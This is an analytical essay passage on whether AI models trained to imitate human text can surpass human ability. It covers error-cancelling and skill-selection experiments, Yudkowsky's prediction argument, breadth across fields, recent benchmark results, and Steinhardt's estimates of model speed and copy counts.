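In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced chess with invented facts about fictional people and places, which let them control exactly what each source got right. Each simulated expert wrote sentences using the correct version of a fixed share of the facts and a randomly chosen wrong version of the rest. When 100 experts were each right about only 20% of the facts, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but close to 20% at a temperature of 1.

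For a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the correct answer, which was still the most common answer because the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. If 30 experts had shared one misconception, it would have been more common than the correct answer, and a low temperature would have made the model repeat the misconception every time.

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions, and that a vote therefore can't be relied on in general. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, or if it can combine facts that different experts hold, but those gains come from covering many fields. Abreu and colleagues also leave out "skill discovery", their term for finding an ability that none of the sources had.

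People seem to differ enough for pooling to be worthwhile. *Wisdom from Diversity* reports that groups of people kept becoming more accurate as the groups grew, while groups of language models soon stopped improving.

### When predicting a text is harder than writing it

A vote can only bring out answers that people already give. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model could find solutions a human expert could not devise. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI risk writer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that training could take a model past human ability. He says predicting a text can take more ability than writing it, so pre-training keeps rewarding improvement after a model has matched the writer.

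One of his examples uses a hash function, which turns a text such as a password into a string of characters. A good hash function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Someone making a list of hashes, each followed by its original text, starts from the text and needs only a few lines of code. A model predicting that list receives each hash first, and can reliably predict the text that follows only by reversing the function.

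Scientific papers are a less artificial example. Researchers run an experiment and write down what happened. A model that has only the methods section has to predict the results, and the researchers may have run the experiment because they couldn't predict them. Similarly, predicting a news report can require predicting an event that nobody expected.

Later versions of the argument use observations of nature. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of Tycho Brahe, a sixteenth-century astronomer who recorded the positions of Mars but never worked out the laws behind them. A model would predict his next entry better if it had learned those laws. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, from mid-2026, uses the example of doctors writing case notes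 on a disease they don't understand. The doctors can wait for each fever to occur before recording it, but a model has to predict it.

If a model did learn something this way, a direct question might not reveal it. Cunningham compares asking where Venus will be on June 16 with starting the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". People answer the question using their best theory, so a model that predicts their answers well will repeat the theory's errors. The unfinished sentence would normally end with what an observer recorded, so a model completing it could be right even where the theory is wrong.

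*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* takes its main example from chess. The internet contains many games between chess engines, which play far better than any person. A model that predicted those games well would have to play at the engines' level, even though people put the games online. The paper also argues that text records more than its writers understand.

The engine example is valid, but it is weaker evidence against step 2 than it seems, because a model that learned superhuman chess from an engine would still be no better than the engine it imitated. The example mainly shows that step 1 is loosely worded. Developers train models on text that people have published, and some of that text, including engine games, contains ideas that people didn't think of.

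The engine example also has some experimental support. According to *Chessformer (2026)*, networks that don't calculate future moves can reach grandmaster strength when researchers train them to reproduce a strong engine's judgments. *Beyond Search-Imitation (2026)* uses the word "master" instead, because online ratings run high and nobody has tested these networks in slow games. Either way, the networks are weaker than the engine they learned from, which looks many moves ahead while they have to produce a move in one pass.

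### What a trained model actually reaches

Those networks illustrate the main reply to Yudkowsky, that training on an unlimited task can still produce a limited system. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting under Yudkowsky's post, agreed that a predictor would become much smarter than a person in the limit. But he didn't think the difficulty of perfect prediction was much evidence about models that are nowhere near it. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which you see an encrypted version of your opponent's move before choosing yours. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is in a sense harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games is unimpressive, because random play does as well.

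Christiano also distinguished two ways a model could make a good forecast. It could predict the outcome of a news story directly, or it could predict the words of a person reasoning about the story step by step. If the second works better, much of the model's ability comes from copying human methods. He expected imitating human reasoning to be the most useful way to apply models to most economically relevant tasks, and expected AI to transform the world well before models stopped needing it.

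Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected to the claim that a model's task is harder than being a human. He argued that brains also predict what their senses will receive next, and that this task has no upper limit either. A friend of his helped analyze the particle collisions that revealed the Higgs boson, which required a human brain to predict the output of an enormous machine. Kulveit focuses instead on how a system uses its limited resources. The most efficient way to predict a person's systematic errors may be to reproduce the process that causes them. It would make little sense to put much effort into predicting the person's random errors, which are like lottery numbers.

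Yudkowsky answered in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that he had been replying to a simpler argument, the claim that training on human text can't make a model smarter than the text. He had not meant that human tasks are easier in principle. Later reviewers of the post were still divided. One thought its conclusion was right but its reasoning was faulty. Another defended the post, saying it was about whether training stops rewarding improvement at human level, which it doesn't. A third considered the question of a model trained only to predict human text "academic in 2024", because developers had added so many other kinds of training.

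The defenders are right about step 2 as a statement of what is possible. Nothing in the training penalty marks the point at which a model equals the writer, and Christiano and Kulveit both accept this. But training improves a model in small adjustments, each of which has to reduce the penalty a little. How far real training gets therefore depends on whether a partly correct method predicts better than guessing, and Yudkowsky's examples differ on this. A partly correct method for breaking a good hash function does no better than guessing, so no series of small improvements leads to breaking it. With Brahe's tables, a model that has Mars moving at a constant speed predicts better than one that guesses, and one that allows for the planet's backward loops does better still.

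Even there, better predictions don't guarantee that a model has learned the law. The page with the story of Brahe also mentions studies in which language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics. It treats whether current methods are enough as a separate question from what is possible in principle.

### A model trained only on human games

In the same discussion, a commenter called titotal proposed a test: training an advanced language model on every recorded human chess game, excluding games played by engines and games in which somebody cheated with one. Titotal expected the model to become superb at predicting the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the leading player of his generation, but to lose badly to the chess engine Stockfish, because the model is trained to play like a human and Stockfish is built to win.

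Tom Shlomi replied that text doesn't always follow the order of events. If game records state the winner before the moves, a user can begin with "This is a game which white wins" and let the model continue. He thought a good enough predictor would then play at a superhuman level. Zhang and colleagues mention related work on Decision Transformer, which is trained on sequences labeled with their scores and then prompted for a higher score than any in the training data.

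Shlomi's method would certainly help, but a simple example suggests it would mostly help the model avoid blunders. Suppose that in some position, people playing White choose a solid move about 80% of the time and win half of those games. They blunder 20% of the time and then win one game in twenty. One time in a thousand, they find a brilliant move that wins 90% of the time. Among the games White won, the blunder's share drops from 20% to about 2%, while the brilliant move's share rises from 0.1% to about 0.2%. So asking for a win removes most of the blunders, much as a low temperature does, but barely affects how often the model plays the brilliant move.

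A program could go further by comparing the predicted results of all the legal moves and choosing the best. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* describes a similar method, which uses an imitation network to pick the move with the best expected result for a player of a given rating who then carries on unaided. These moves led to results over 2% better than Stockfish's moves did for players rated 800, and about 0.3% better for players rated 2400. The same network simulated the players, which probably inflates the advantage. The moves are also chosen for a fallible player, and a champion facing Stockfish would need different ones. Still, a network trained only on human games could be used to find helpful moves that the players in those games weren't making.

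Titotal conceded that a future model might beat the best human by matching the pattern of a winning game, but not that it would approach Stockfish. The capped models in *Transcendence* are the closest evidence, but they play far below Carlsen's level. If *Transcendence* correctly explains why the third model failed, a model trained on the strongest players would gain less from cancelled errors than one trained on beginners, because strong players make fewer careless mistakes and have studied much of the same theory.

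### The typical person, the expert and the best

Step 2 is false if "human level" means the level of the typical person. A predictor given an expert's text continues it as an expert would, so its ability is not limited to the median of the people who wrote the training text. Even a model that imitated only mediocre legal translators would translate the German contract better than most people.

The claim is also false if "human level" means the level of an expert, and "expert" means the median practitioner. Text by good practitioners is plentiful in most professions, and a model run at low temperature avoids many of the mistakes that individual practitioners make. The main exception is a field in which practitioners all make the same mistake, because the model will probably make it too.

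Whether a model can surpass the best person is harder to settle, partly because "the best person" can mean the best one it imitates or the best one alive. Zhang and colleagues showed that a model can beat every player in its training data, which refutes step 2 as people usually state it. But the best players in that data were weak. When a model's sources include the world's leading specialists, there is less random error to remove, and the remaining errors more often come from something nobody in the field understands. Imitation could in principle overcome those errors too, through results sections and planetary tables, but none of these experiments shows a model doing so.

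Cunningham distinguishes between beating the best individual across a set of questions and beating the best person on each question. He thinks imitation can easily achieve the first by reducing noise and combining expertise. The second would take more, such as noticing a pattern in the data that people had missed, and in 2023 he could find no clear example of a language model doing that. A defender can therefore still reasonably predict that imitation alone will level off near the best specialists on a single difficult task, but it is wrong to claim, as in Step 2, that it must.

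## Expert ability in every field at once

A system's breadth is how many different tasks or fields it handles at a given depth. The chess experiments provide little evidence about breadth, because every player and model in them only played chess. Step 2 of the imitation-ceiling objection is weakest on breadth, because a system can surpass every individual in breadth without being better than an ordinary expert at anything.

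Suppose the German supply contract is for industrial solvents. The buyer needs a contract lawyer, a chemist, a customs specialist, an accountant and somebody who reads legal German. Software only as good as a competent practitioner in each field would not outdo any of these five people at their own job, but it could do all five jobs, and there may be no living person who can.

### How rare it is to be good at everything

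Say one person in ten reaches a certain standard in each of five fields. If the fields are independent, being good at one makes a person no more likely to be good at another, and the share of people who reach the standard in all five is

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

or one in 100,000. In a world of eight billion people, that is 80,000 people. Each further field divides the number by ten, so with ten fields the expected number of people is 0.8.

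Abilities are not independent. Psychologists have long found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so all-rounders are more common than this calculation suggests. The table shows how much more common they are if ability in each field follows a bell curve and every pair of fields has the same correlation.

| Correlation between any two fields | Share of people who reach the standard in all five |
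|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.25 | about 1 in 1,200 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 170 |
| 0.75 | about 1 in 45 |
| 1 (the same people are good at everything) | 1 in 10 |

Even a modest correlation changes the estimate greatly. For school subjects, "one in 100,000" is probably wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

The correction is smaller for professional skills, and may even go the other way. Talent for law and talent for chemistry may go together, but somebody who spends seven years becoming a chemist has seven fewer years to become a lawyer. Professional standards are also far stricter than one in ten. If one person in a thousand met the standard in each of five independent professions, one in a quadrillion would meet all five, and far fewer than a quadrillion people have ever lived.

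These figures measure how rare a combination of abilities is, not how powerful it is. In each field of the first example, 800 million people would equal or beat a system that just reached the standard, and a team of five could match it in every field. The system has an advantage over the team mainly when a job needs all the knowledge in one place. For example, a chemist might know that a solvent ignites easily, and a customs specialist might know that this changes its tariff class, but neither might notice that the contract makes the buyer pay the extra duty.

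### Choosing the right expert to imitate

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu and colleagues, August 2025) describes two ways a model can become broader than its sources. The first, "skill selection", is answering each question the way people who know the subject would.

Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 30% of chemical ones, and a chemist does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If the lawyer wrote 80% of the text about law and the chemist 80% of the text about chemistry, a model trained to imitate their writing perfectly gets $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 78\%$ of the legal questions right and the same share of the chemical ones, so it outscores both of them. If each had written equally about both subjects, the model would score 60% like them, and if each had written mostly about the other's subject, it would do worse.

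Abreu and colleagues prove a general condition for two sources, $a$ and $b$. The model can outperform both only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_a(x)$ is how well source $a$ does on question $x$, $g_a(x)$ is the probability that a text on $x$ comes from source $a$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the test questions. In words, whoever is better on a question must also tend to be the one who writes about it.

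This matters for step 2 because the imitator in the example gives each answer exactly as often as its sources do. The theorem that such an imitator can't beat its best source assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. When people specialize, that assumption fails, and the imitator can outscore everyone it imitates, even without low-temperature sampling or a majority vote.

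To test this, Abreu and colleagues sorted their invented facts about fictional people and places into 5,000 clusters, which stood for fields. In one version, each simulated expert knew 10% of the facts, and in another only 1%. The researchers also varied how strictly the experts kept to what they knew. At the strictest setting, an expert's chance of writing down a fact equaled the expert's accuracy in the cluster containing that fact. At the loosest, an expert who knew nothing about a cluster still wrote down a fifth of its facts, and got them wrong.

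They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a million paragraphs of this text. With enough experts, it answered almost every question correctly, even when each expert knew only 1% of the answers. Accuracy improved as the experts kept more closely to their own fields.

So the model contained about a hundred times as much knowledge as any one of its sources, all of it already known to at least one of them. Real text is messier than the text in the experiment, where even the experts who strayed most from their own fields kept fairly closely to them. On a subject such as dieting, people who know little may write far more than people who know a lot.

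### Joining what different experts know

The second way, "skill generalization", is to answer questions that no single source could answer. Suppose one expert has written that Ana Veld was born in Torland, and another has written that the capital of Torland is Mirren. A reader of both can name the capital of the country where Ana Veld was born, though neither expert could.

In this experiment, each expert knew one cluster of facts and wrote only true statements. Abreu and colleagues used a larger model, with a billion parameters, and showed it 80,000 joined facts, each from within one expert's cluster, so it could learn the form of the question. Then they asked it to join facts from different clusters.

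The model knew nearly all the separate facts but got only 34% of the joined ones right. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the answer that most often goes with words like "the capital of", would have scored about 20%. Rewording the paragraphs of separate facts in various ways raised the model's score to 37%, while rewording the joined examples had no effect. Letting the model write out the step in between raised its score above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into skill selection. Once the model has written "Torland", some expert could have answered the remaining question.

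The models were small and the facts were artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The more interesting result is that a model can know both facts needed for an inference and still fail to combine them. Whether it succeeds depends partly on whether something leads it to write down the middle step.

### Why so much knowledge produced so few discoveries

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the same problem on a larger scale. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question*, he asked a scientist why models that had memorized nearly all of human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure.

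Patel's question is a good one, and it is a problem for anyone who thinks breadth alone makes a system superhuman. By the calculation above, a model with expert knowledge of twenty fields has a combination that no person has had. If discoveries come from combining fields, it should have been making them constantly. The blogger had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked for them, but was less sure by the time of the post, which repeats Patel's remark that nobody had given him a good answer.

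The essayist Gwern offers one explanation in *LLM Daydreaming*. Chatbots of the kind Patel had in mind are frozen after training, so they can't build on what they worked out yesterday. Gwern compares them to people with amnesia who can't form new memories, and knows of nobody with that condition who produced a major new idea. Chatbots also think only when given a task, while people's minds keep working in the background and occasionally find a connection unrelated to what they were doing.

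Gwern says plainly that he doesn't know how the brain does this, but sketches a procedure that would have a similar effect:

1. Software picks two items at random from a store of knowledge.
2. A model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. A second model, acting as a critic, scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The software adds the best results to the store, where they can combine with other items later.

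The scheme relies on good ideas being easier to recognize than to produce. It is expensive because nearly all pairs are worthless, and even one million facts form about 500 billion pairs. Judging by how people do it, Gwern estimates the extra cost at up to twenty times that of an ordinary answer, and doubts that many users would pay it for an occasional insight. On this account, models had the knowledge needed for discoveries, but nobody was paying for the search.

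### The unit distance conjecture

A result from May 2026 allows a partial test. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart, among $n$ points on a flat sheet, grows with $n$. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and four points that form two equilateral triangles with one-unit sides and a shared side give five. In a suitably scaled square grid, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than $n$, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More exactly, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, the number of pairs should stay below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough.

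An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture with arrangements of points that have more unit distances than the conjecture allows. The problem belongs to combinatorial geometry, and a child can understand it. The disproof used ideas from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that studies extensions of the whole numbers.

That is a new connection between two bodies of knowledge, and it led to a discovery, so Patel's observation no longer holds. It also counts against the stronger part of Gwern's explanation, that models can't get far from what is already known until they can learn continually and think in the background, because this result didn't require having a model search random pairs of facts for connections.

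But the model had a famous problem to work on. Somebody had already decided that the question was worth asking, which narrowed the search enormously, because the model only had to look for tools that bear on one problem, while Gwern's procedure has to consider every pair of facts. Patel's imaginary reader notices the cure without anyone asking about the disease. The disproof is no evidence that models do this, and neither are most of the mathematical results that followed it in 2026, since they also answered questions that people had posed. The 2023 quip therefore seems more plausible than it did, at least for later models, since people did have to ask the questions, though the models also had to become good enough to answer them.

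The disproof shows that a model can use wide knowledge taken from human text to produce something new. But OpenAI's reasoning models get extensive reinforcement learning after pre-training, so it is still an open question whether a model trained only to imitate people could have used that knowledge in this way.

### Where the gaps are

Leading models passed human level in breadth years ago, but they are bad at some things most people find easy. Several researchers have tried to measure this unevenness.

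*A Definition of AGI*, from October 2025, takes ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence and gives each a tenth of the total score. A system that scored 100% would match a highly proficient, well-educated adult.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
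| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Seeing | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for storing memories come from questions such as whether the system can recall a shopping list from earlier in the day or the name of somebody it met yesterday. Developers partly compensate by letting models read very long documents within a single conversation. Hendrycks, Song and their co-authors call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they can make a system look more general than it is. They say their own total score could also mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero for long-term memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia.

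*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total hides this because it is a plain average of the ten ability scores, so full marks in mathematics offset a zero in memory. GPT-5 would get zero with a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root.

The score in *A Definition of AGI* is useful for finding gaps, but it doesn't measure breadth beyond one person's. No ability can earn more than ten points, and the knowledge questions cover only what most well-educated people have come across. GPT-5 got nine points for knowing roughly what such a person knows, and would have got no more for also knowing Byzantine tax law and the chemistry of solvents. The published scores are also out of date, since in August 2026 the paper's website still listed GPT-5 as the newest model, several generations behind the best ones.

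### An exam that no single person could pass

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has questions at the frontier of knowledge in dozens of subjects, from mathematics to the humanities. According to the University of Sydney (2026), nearly a thousand experts contributed to the final set of 2,500 questions, and the organizers rejected any question that a leading model could answer at the time.

Early in 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* gives 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with tools. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, also with tools.

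The first figure makes the rise look somewhat steeper than it was. The organizers had removed the questions that models could answer, so the early scores were bound to be low, and later models with tools had an advantage. Even so, going from 8% to 74% in under two years is a very large change.

No individual could come anywhere near 74% on the exam. A specialist whose field makes up 2% of it would score 2% if she answered every question in her field and none outside it. A score of 74% is below "human level" only when compared with the 100% that the experts who wrote the questions would reach as a group, each working on their own subject.

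### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on tasks that most people can do. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in families of four, each made up of an original question and three close variants. The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and across a whole family. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies the best of them as GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 92.4% on this measure. Some smaller models scored below 20%.

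Part of that drop is arithmetic. A person or model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The models' failures seem to come from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability, because the top five could solve every family when given four tries.

The selection of questions also makes the models look worse than they would on easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. The results can therefore show that such weak spots exist, but not how common they are.

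Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than it did with text. But models can outscore people on some visual tests. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial judgment with questions such as which object is closer to another. GPT-6 Astra got 94.2% of those right, and the human participants got 87.2%. On harder questions about whether objects lie within a certain distance, it scored 85.6% and they scored 71.3%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. Still, the model's lead was largest on the questions that people found hardest.

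Some gaps have closed quickly. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, was meant to show that ordinary people could still beat the best models. Nine people averaged 83.7% on it. The claim that they outperform every model tested is now crossed out on its website.

The remaining errors matter most in long jobs. Software that gets each simple step right 98% of the time will finish a 50-step job without a mistake only 36% of the time, unless something catches the errors. A firm that uses software with expert knowledge of law and chemistry to handle its solvent contract may still need someone to check that the number of drums in the photograph matches the invoice.

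### Above any human and below most humans

Two accurate descriptions of GPT-6 Astra can differ widely depending on the task. AGI Society lists its score as 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. The percentages aren't on the same scale, but most office workers can operate a computer and hardly any could attempt the mathematics.

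Its score on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on whether it could keep its earlier reasoning. It scored 62.7% with the organizers' standard software and 99.9% with software that kept that reasoning available from one request to the next. On 96% of levels it also needed fewer moves than the median human baseline. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* observes that what it learns disappears when the run ends.

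"Above any human" can mean that no person equals the system at everything it does. This is easily true of a leading model, because nobody matches it in mathematics, law, chemistry and dozens of languages at once. Comparing them on more tasks can't make it false, because a person who falls short on one task still falls short on that task when others are added.

"Human level" can also mean that the system is at least as good as every person at every task. A system fails this standard if any person does even one task better. For example, if most people can count a group of mugs correctly every time and the model sometimes can't, it is worse than most people at counting mugs, however much it knows about everything else.

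The two meanings give different results because the system's abilities are so uneven. Any overall verdict then depends on how much each task counts, as in Majumdar's proof. *A Definition of AGI* weights every ability equally and gives no credit beyond the level of one proficient adult, while Humanity's Last Exam gives credit only for specialist knowledge. A model can therefore do badly on the first and better than any individual on the second without either test being wrong.

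Skill selection therefore refutes the claim that no model trained on human text is broader than a person, and it requires only imitation. A defender of the imitation-ceiling objection can still say that models fall short of human level as long as they do some ordinary things worse than ordinary people. But that standard requires matching people at everything, and a model can fail to meet it while being better than any individual at most of what a firm, a laboratory or an army would want from it.

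The argument over GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 went much the same way. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, replied that Huang had given no evidence or definitions. Forrester, a consultancy, then applied criteria it had published a year earlier and concluded that AGI was here but "barely competent".

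## Speed and the number of copies

Training a model to imitate human text does not limit how fast it runs. Suppose a legal translator spent a week on the German supply contract. The model learns from her finished translation, which would look the same if she had written it in an hour. Similarly, a model that took a minute over each token in pre-training would receive the same penalty as one that made the same predictions in a millisecond. The trained model's speed depends on its size, the chips it runs on and the software that divides the work among them.

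Human text doesn't limit the number of copies either. A trained model is a file of numbers, and its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Loading another copy of translation software takes far less time than the years needed to train another legal translator. A model trained on human text tends to reason in written steps much like a person's, but it can get through them faster, and ten thousand copies can do so at once. Step 2 of the imitation-ceiling objection therefore doesn't apply to speed or the number of copies.

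### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, distinguishes three ways a system could far exceed people. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. For example, a simulated human brain running ten thousand times faster than a real one could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds organized so that together they far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, roughly in the way that people are smarter than chimpanzees.

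Depth corresponds to the quality form, speed to the speed form, and the number of copies to the collective form. Breadth is closest to the collective form, because a team of specialists can cover as many fields as a language model. The match is inexact because a single copy of the model has all that knowledge.

A ceiling on imitation could rule out only the quality form of superintelligence. By definition, a speed superintelligence does nothing a person couldn't do with enough time. So even if the objection is right about depth in every field, the same model could still be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. His standard is demanding, though. Ten thousand copies of a competent translator would amount to a very large translation agency, which falls well short of outperforming every existing organization across many fields. He also thought that any one of the three forms could eventually develop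 the technology to create the other two. If so, a limit on the depth of today's models would not limit what they could help build.

### Steinhardt's calculation

In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt estimated how fast a leading model in 2030, which he called GPT2030, might run and how many copies of it there might be. He started from the assumption that a company with enough computing power to train a model can also run a great many copies of it.

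He began with GPT-3, a language model from 2020:

1. A person thinks at about 380 words a minute. At 1.33 tokens a word, that is roughly 500 tokens a minute.
2. Training GPT-3 took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, and producing one token with it takes about $3.5 \times 10^{11}$. The computing power used for training could therefore have produced about $9 \times 10^{11}$ tokens.
3. At 500 tokens a minute, a person would need about 1.8 billion minutes to think that many tokens, which is roughly 3,400 years without sleep.

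For 2030 he assumed a training run of $10^{28}$ operations, about 33,000 times GPT-3's. Developers use a larger budget partly to make the model bigger, which makes each token more expensive. By the rule he used, the best size for a model grows with the square root of the training budget, so the budget grows 33,000-fold while the cost of a token grows only about 180-fold. The budget then pays for about 180 times as many tokens. GPT-3 was also about four times larger than it should have been for its budget, which adds another factor of four:

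$$3{,}400 \times 180 \times 4 \approx 2.5 \text{ million years}$$

Steinhardt lowered this to 1.8 million years, mainly because developers might run short of training text. He thought there was an even chance that the true figure would fall between 400,000 and 10 million years.

Steinhardt also expected each copy to work at five times human speed. At that speed, 1.8 million copies would do 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. But that much work requires a fixed amount of computing, so the time it takes depends on the number of chips. If the training run took 1.2 years, the same chips would need another 1.2 years to do the work, and finishing in 2.4 months would take six times as many chips. Steinhardt allowed for this in a separate estimate that the training chips could run 1.5 million copies at human speed.

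In *How much is 1.8 million years of work?*, Hadshar converts these figures into a number of human workers. She assumes that people work 2,000 hours a year rather than around the clock, so doing 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months would take about 40 million people. For comparison, the world has around 30 million software engineers, and Germany's labor force is about 44 million. Hadshar counts only hours, so the comparison assumes that an hour of the model's work is worth an hour of a person's.

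### Exchanging copies for speed

An owner can also give up copies to make the remaining ones faster. Splitting one copy's calculations across more chips makes it run faster, but the chips lose some time passing results to each other. Steinhardt estimates that the chips that run $k^3$ copies could instead run one copy $k^2$ times as fast. With $k = 5$, an owner would replace 125 copies with one that runs 25 times as fast, and total output would fall to a fifth.

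Applied to GPT2030, this rule turns 1.8 million copies at five times human speed into 14,400 copies at 125 times human speed. Each copy does a year's work in about three days, so together they do 14,400 years of work in that time. Steinhardt wrote that they could do 360,000 years of work in those three days, but by his own rule that would take them 2.4 months. Doing it in three days would take 25 times as many chips.

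Developers already sell something like this exchange. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), customers can pay twice the usual price for a fast mode that produces tokens up to 2.5 times as fast. Under Steinhardt's rule, each token would cost about 1.6 times as much at that speed, which is roughly consistent with the price charged, although prices also reflect what customers will pay.

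### How the assumptions compare with 2026

In April 2023, Steinhardt measured GPT-4's output at about 370 words a minute, almost exactly his figure for the speed of human thought. He forecast five times human speed for 2030, which is about 2,500 tokens a minute.

At least one model had reached that rate by August 2026. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite published proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. In one experiment, the agents worked one at a time for 51.4 hours and produced 7.6 million tokens, or about 2,480 a minute. That includes time spent waiting for Lean, which took several minutes to process some files. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a much larger project with a lower rate. Its 1,000 agents averaged about 1,160 tokens a minute each,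 a little over twice Steinhardt's human rate.

The human rate is the weakest number in the comparison. The rate of 380 words a minute is for inner speech as people experience it, in clipped fragments. The study Steinhardt took it from also gives a rate of about 4,200 words a minute for the same thoughts written out as full sentences. GPT-5.6 Sol's 2,480 tokens a minute are about 1,900 words, which is five times the first human rate and less than half the second. Timing a person and a model on the same task would be better, as in the contract example, where the software took three minutes.

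Steinhardt's forecast of the size of training runs may be too low. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the largest known run used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, for the 2025 model Grok 4, and that the size of leading runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continues, a run of $10^{28}$ operations would come about two years after Grok 4, in 2027.

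In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The difference came largely from newer chips that are better suited to running agents. Steinhardt's method would miss this difference because it counts only arithmetic operations. A 4.6-fold rise in capacity means 4.6 times as many copies only if the model stays the same. Developers can also use the extra capacity to run larger models or to let each copy reason for longer.

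### Steps that have to happen in order

Adding copies speeds up only the parts of a job that can be done at the same time. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the speedup when a share $p$ of the work can be divided among $n$ workers:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

Suppose a job takes one person 100 hours, and 90% of it can be divided. The other ten hours of work have to be done in order, so the job takes at least ten hours at human speed. The table gives the speedup, first for copies that work at human speed and then for copies five times as fast.

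| Number of copies | At human speed | At five times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 26 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 50 |
| No limit | 10 | 50 |

Going from 100 copies to 1,000 saves almost no time, but running each copy faster also shortens the ten hours of work that can't be divided, so it can make sense to give up copies for speed even though total output falls. A thousand copies at human speed would finish this job in just over ten hours. By Steinhardt's rule, the same chips could run eight copies at 25 times human speed, which would finish it in about 51 minutes.

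Nie and colleagues measured the effect on a proof of Glauberman's Z* theorem, a result about finite groups. Letting up to ten agents work at once cut the time from 51.4 hours to 12.3, making the work 4.2 times as fast, but used 46% more tokens. By Amdahl's law, that speedup would fit a proof in which about 85% of the work could be divided. Even unlimited copies would then have needed about eight hours. The longest-running single agent took 7.6 hours, so this estimate seems reasonable.

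How much of a job must be done in order depends partly on how people organize it. Mathematical results often form long chains, each relying on the one before. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) describes a platform that stores every theorem's statement separately from its proof. An agent can use a statement before anybody has proved it, so agents can work on all the links in a chain at once. If a statement turns out to be false, the work that relied on it may be wasted.

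### Experiments that take real time

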